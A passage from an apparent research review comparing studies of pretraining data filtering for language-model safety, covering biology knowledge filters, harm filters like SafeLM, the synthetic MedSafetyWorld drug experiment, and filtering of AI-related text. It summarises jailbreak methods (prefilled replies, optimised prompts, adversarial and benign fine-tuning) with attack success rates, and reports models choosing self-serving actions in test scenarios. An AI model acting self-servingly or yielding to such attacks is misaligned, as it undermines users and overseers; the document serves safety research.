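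Wallace and colleagues also suggest that extra pretraining on biology might bring an attacker no quick gains, since gpt-oss seems to have lost little from filtering. But among the study's limitations, they say that putting back the filtered documents, which they didn't try, could make the model more capable than their own attack did.

Comparing the filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one would distinguish these possibilities, especially if researchers tested both with and without a browser. Suppose the unfiltered model scored 50% without browsing and 60% with it, while the filtered model scored 40% and 58%. The filter would have lowered the score by 10 points without browsing but only 2 points with it, so the browser would have undone most of the filter's effect. If both models instead went from 40% to 58%, the filter would have made no difference on that test. OpenAI's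 published results for gpt-oss are compatible with either scenario.

Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, more than 130 times as many as one of the runs by O'Brien and colleagues, so OpenAI is unlikely to train a full twin on unfiltered data. The smaller model needed almost ten times fewer hours, so it is a more realistic candidate. OpenAI could use even less compute by training the existing model on the documents it removed and measuring how much its biology scores rise, although some of the rise might come from the extra training rather than from those documents.

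## Why do the evaluations disagree?

The table shows the results on each test. Harm filtering removes toxic text or examples of harmful behaviour, and knowledge filtering removes text about a hazardous subject, mostly biology so far. Each cell compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one, and "better" means safer.

| Test | Harm filtering | Knowledge filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity prompts, before correction | Better | No data |
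| Toxicity prompts, after correction | Better in one study, worse in another | No data |
| Plain harmful requests, after safety tuning | About the same (filtering plus added text) | No data |
| Exam questions on the filtered subject | Not applicable | Better |
| Few-shot prompts | Worse | Better |
| Optimised prompts | About the same | Better |
| Benign fine-tuning | Slightly worse | Better |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | About the same | Better |
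| Relevant passage in the prompt | No data | About the same |
| Long conversations | No data | No data |

Only the two kinds of jailbreak prompt and the two kinds of fine-tuning have results in both columns. On all four, knowledge filtering made models safer, while harm filtering made no consistent difference or made them less safe. This contrast may come partly from a real difference between facts and habits, and partly from how researchers built the filters, the tests and the models.

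### Facts and habits

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to explain why their biology filter withstood attacks when filters for harmful text had not. They started from a claim in both *Safety Pretraining* and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a model sometimes has to encounter harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it. We call this claim the exposure hypothesis.

They suggest it applies only to propensities, not to precise knowledge, which "arises only from a small subset of training documents" that a filter can remove.

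If exposure helped with everything, a model that had never read about virology should be easier to turn into a source of virology information than one that had. The biology results count strongly against that. The restricted version fits all four tests with results in both columns, but O'Brien and colleagues proposed it after seeing most of these results, and they call it speculation. It still needs testing on new results.

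Even for propensities, some results conflict with the exposure hypothesis. Welbl and colleagues found that their filtered model stayed less toxic than the unfiltered one after steering, whereas the hypothesis predicts that it would be harder to correct. In Maini and colleagues' work on SafeLM, raw harmful text made a difference of only five percentage points, while rewritten pages and refusals made a far larger one. This suggests that a model learns more from good responses to harmful content than from the content itself.

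The restricted version also combines precision and rarity, which don't always occur together. For example, it is a precise fact that certain household cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed, but thousands of web pages mention it. Imitating the style of one small extremist group is a habit rather than a precise fact, and few documents would teach it. If filtering depends on rarity, it should fail on the cleaners and succeed on the group's style. The results should be reversed if it depends on precision. Nobody seems to have tested filtering on either example.

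### Working out harmful answers from harmless text

A filter could also fail because the model infers what the filter removed. Li and colleagues built their artificial medical world, MedSafetyWorld, to test this. It contains 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 health effects, some of which they marked as dangerous. A program linked drugs to effects at random, making 20,000 links that each involve one drug and 6,000 that each involve two drugs taken together. It then turned the links into about 2.5 billion tokens of text, using up to 1,400 sentence templates that imitate case reports and reference works.

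The narrow filter removed only statements that go from a dangerous effect to a drug that causes it. The researchers trained a 135-million-parameter model on each of five versions of the text and taught all five models to refuse harmful questions.

They then attacked the models with prefilled replies and, separately, with benign fine-tuning. For the prefilled replies, they reported whichever of two openings worked more often. An attack succeeded only if the model named a correct drug. Each effect has about 13 single-drug causes on average (20,000 / 1,500), so a randomly chosen drug would be correct about once in 750 tries.

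| Pretraining text | ASR with prefilled reply | ASR after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.60% | 43.20% |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.00% | 62.00% |
| All text on dangerous effects removed | Near zero | Near zero |
| Harmful statements removed, safety verdicts added | 7.60% | 2.20% |

The fifth model trained on the unfiltered text. Li and colleagues plot its attack success rate (ASR) but don't give the figures in their text or tables, which leaves the benefit of the narrow filter unclear. The filter would have halved the rate if the unfiltered model named a correct drug for 60% of the prefilled questions, but achieved almost nothing if that model did so for 31%. A reader could mistake the 44.20% in an appendix for the missing rate, but it is for a model that learned safety verdicts only in post-training.

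Removing all text on dangerous effects also lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.46% to 53.89%. One of the three kinds of legitimate question asks about the side effects that this filter deleted. If the three kinds counted equally, and the model had scored 73.46% on each, losing one kind completely would have left it with

2/3 × 73.46 ≈ 49%

The actual score was higher than that, so the missing side effects could account for the whole drop. The filter may not have harmed the model's knowledge of safe drugs and effects.

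Two details make the experiment harder to interpret. The program also wrote sentences that mention a drug and its effect together without saying which causes which, apparently for dangerous effects too. A model could learn the pairing from these sentences and have little left to infer. Li and colleagues also describe the harmless fine-tuning data in two different ways, once as questions about which drug produces a safe effect, which is the same form as the harmful questions, and once as questions about what effect a pair of drugs has. If the first description is correct, it is much less surprising that the refusals disappeared.

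These results are consistent with the idea that filtering works for knowledge, because the narrow filter left each fact in the training data in another form. Only the stricter filter removed the facts, and it brought the rates close to zero, as O'Brien and colleagues would predict.

The experiment does weaken their assumption that dangerous knowledge comes from a small set of documents, because many harmless sentences support each dangerous answer. A developer who filters data on a real subject has to remove both the text that states a hazardous fact and the text that implies it, and may not know which text implies it.

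Rewriting lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in the SafeLM experiments, but in MedSafetyWorld the model trained on rewritten text was easier to attack than the one trained on filtered text. The results probably differ because the tests counted different things. Maini and colleagues measured whether models gave harmful answers to general requests, while Li and colleagues counted correct drug names, which a warning reveals as clearly as an instruction does. Rewriting may well make a model less inclined to give harmful answers, but it may be a poor way to keep facts from the model.

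Propensities can also survive in text that looks harmless. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained models on synthetic records of an AI agent at work and found that deleting the harmful actions didn't lower the rate of misaligned behaviour. The remaining text apparently still passed on the disposition of the model that had generated the records. Ordinary pretraining data may not have this effect, because web text comes from millions of people with no single disposition to pass on. *No Safe Dose* describes a closer parallel to MedSafetyWorld, in which image generators trained on data rated entirely safe still made some unsafe pictures. It attributes these to the models combining elements of individually safe images.

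### When text about AI changes how models behave

Tice and colleagues found evidence that filtering can affect propensities. When they removed most discussion of AI systems from the training text, the resulting base model chose self-serving actions less often.

The filter flagged any document that contained certain terms, such as the name of an AI company or a fictional killer robot, or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "manipulates". The researchers designed it to catch all 230 examples of hostile machines in a labelled sample. It flagged 9.30% of pretraining documents, which they replaced with repeats of randomly chosen documents from the rest. The most common triggers were technical terms such as "machine learning", so the filter also removed a lot of neutral writing. The improvement therefore can't be credited specifically to removing stories about bad AI.

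Separate versions used unfiltered data plus synthetic documents amounting to about 1% of the training text. The documents were invented papers, news articles and story summaries in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one version's documents and badly in another's.

They wrote these documents to match part of their test and held out 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the self-serving action on those questions. In the last column, a standing prompt told the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

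| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 39.6% | 29.2% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 21.7% | 24.6% | 23.1% |
| Unfiltered, good examples added | 5.9% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| Filtered, good examples added | 4.0% | 12.8% | 5.9% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples added throughout | 40.1% | 19.0% | 14.5% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples added only at the end | 67.9% | 39.0% | 38.1% |

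Filtering alone gave an advantage of 18 percentage points before post-training, but only 5 points afterwards, or 8 with the prompt. The gap narrowed mostly because the unfiltered model improved, while the filtered model's rate stayed about the same. Post-training would therefore have provided much of the benefit without filtering.

The good examples had a larger and more lasting effect. After post-training, the model trained on them was still better than the unfiltered model, by about 20 points when tested without the prompt and 24 points with it. Filtering the data as well gave slightly better base models but no consistent gain after post-training. Tice and colleagues conclude that the small extra benefit doesn't justify filtering. Adding the examples also lowered average scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

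These documents worked partly because they closely resembled the test. When the researchers instead added stories with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the results were much weaker. The successful documents also often showed the AI considering the bad option before rejecting it. Testing a version that never mentioned the bad option would show whether the model needs to see that option at all or can learn from the good choice alone.

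The models trained on bad examples provide the best support here for the exposure hypothesis, but also a serious problem for it. After post-training, the model given bad examples throughout pretraining ended up better than the unfiltered one, much as *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* would suggest, but the model given them only in the last billion tokens ended up worse. The first result is puzzling too. On the other part of the test, that model's rate had already begun to fall late in pretraining, before any correction and while it was still being trained on bad examples, and Tice and colleagues have no explanation for this.

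They then trained the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and the rates stayed close to their post-training levels. SafeLM's refusals, in contrast, largely disappeared after one pass through some mathematics problems. The test may explain some of this difference, because choosing between two written options doesn't require the model to refuse, and benign fine-tuning seems to damage refusal most.

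Pretraining data shapes how a model tends to behave, and removing some of it can improve that behaviour. But Tice and colleagues didn't try jailbreaks or adversarial fine-tuning, the tests on which harm filtering has done worst. Their results therefore don't contradict the narrower claim by O'Brien and colleagues that filtering doesn't make good behaviour hold up under attack.

### What a test can detect

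Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. For example, the models looked alike after safety tuning because their scores were all near the bottom of the scale, which hid any differences (a floor effect). The biology filter looks weaker on multiple-choice tests than on cloze tests because the answer options contain clues to the correct answer.

Even the ranking of two models can depend on how a test counts success. The table compares SafeLM with Li and colleagues' standard model under their two grading rules, one based on whether a response lacks a stock refusal and the other on whether it tends to comply. A lower success rate is safer.

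| Attack | No refusal, standard model | No refusal, SafeLM | Complies, standard model | Complies, SafeLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled replies | 91.92% | 95.76% | 64.24% | 60.91% |
| Optimised prompts, DirectHarm4 | 89.93% | 79.45% | 21.19% | 24.89% |
| Optimised prompts, AdvBench | 33.93% | 55.56% | 35.70% | 23.55% |

For every attack, the two rules rank the models' safety in opposite order. The differences on prefilled replies are small enough to be chance, but those on AdvBench are large under both rules. These models aren't a matched pair, so the figures don't measure the effect of filtering. They do show that two studies of the same models could reach opposite conclusions if each reported results under a different rule.

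Tice and colleagues also got conflicting results. Their filtered base model did better than the unfiltered one on the scenarios, but worse on a personality test that measures traits such as manipulativeness. The researchers think the filtered training data contained so little about AI systems that the model answered the personality questions almost at random. Random answers make a model look alarming on a test where most models choose the decent answer.

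Random answers affect the scenarios too. The researchers presented each scenario's two actions in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would choose the self-serving one exactly 50% of the time. The unfiltered base model's rates of 45% and 40% aren't far below that, and it was the model most influenced by the order of the options. It probably chose some of the self-serving options because of their position. Content does affect the models' choices, since the model that saw bad examples at the end reached 67.9%, but a rate near 50% is weak evidence of bad intentions.

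Results also depend on the size of the attack. A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable, but a model that withstands one attack might still fail under a larger one. Further research is therefore more likely to change the "better" results for knowledge filtering under attack than the evidence that harm-filtered models can be broken.

Differences in measurement can't explain everything in the table. When models were given the same training on encyclopedia articles and tested on the same questions, those protected by circuit breaking regained their biology scores, but filtered models did not.

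### What else differed between the studies

A comparison across studies also has to deal with different models and different data.

| Study | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Text for the comparison model | Changes besides removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* | 1 billion | 20 to 26 billion | Cleaned web pages | Forum posts added |
| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion | About 600 billion | Mainly educational web pages | Rewriting, refusals, moral lessons and tags in the full version |
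| Li and colleagues, main experiment | 1.7 billion | 100 billion | Educational web pages | Safety verdicts added, with no unfiltered model |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | General web text and science | Some text repeated |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | General web text | Some text repeated, examples added in some versions |

None of the comparison models were trained on raw web text. In the studies of harmful behaviour, the comparison text was already fairly clean, so a harm filter had little to remove. In the biology study, the text included extra scientific writing, which gave the filter more to remove. This difference alone could make knowledge filtering look more effective than harm filtering.

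Differences in training can be larger than the effects under study. Maini et al. and Li et al. each trained a standard model with 1.7 billion parameters, largely on educational web pages, and tested it before post-training on harmful requests rewritten as the openings of texts. The attack success rate was 44.1% for Maini et al.'s model and 9.89% for Li et al.'s. SafeLM's full method, with SafeBeam, lowered the 44.1% rate by 32.5 percentage points, slightly less than the gap between the two standard models. Li et al.'s model was trained on about a sixth as much text, and the judging may also have differed. Whatever the cause of the gap, it would be a mistake to compare a safety method from one study with a baseline from the other.

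Filtering could become more important or less important as models grow. Tice and colleagues cite research by Ji and colleagues suggesting that habits from pretraining become harder to change in larger models. But Li and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters, some with safety verdicts only in post-training and others with verdicts in pretraining as well. The first group became much better at recognising unsafe text as size increased, though it never caught up with the second. If post-training works better on large models, filtering might matter less for them.

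The evidence can separate a few of the explanations, mostly where a single study varied one thing at a time. The biology models show that models don't need exposure to resist attacks on knowledge. MedSafetyWorld shows that filtering out harmful statements and filtering out a whole subject can have very different results, even when both aim at the same dangerous answers. The experiments on SafeLM and on text about AI show that adding good examples can improve propensities more than removing bad ones.

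The contrast between filtering out knowledge and filtering out propensities remains confounded. O'Brien and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison when they attacked both their own biology models and two SafeLM models with similar methods. But the biology models were about four times larger, had no safety tuning, and were scored on how many exam questions they answered correctly, while the SafeLM models were assistants whose scores depended partly on whether they refused. The biology filter also removed nearly everything it could identify on one subject, whereas no filter could remove every trace of rudeness or bad advice from the web. Any of these differences might explain why one kind of filtering withstood the attacks and the other didn't.

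A better comparison could build on the unfiltered and biology-filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues have released. Somebody could train a third model of the same size on the same text with harmful behaviour filtered out, give all three the same safety tuning, and attack them with requests inside and outside biology. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one such model from scratch, including post-training, at about $35,000.
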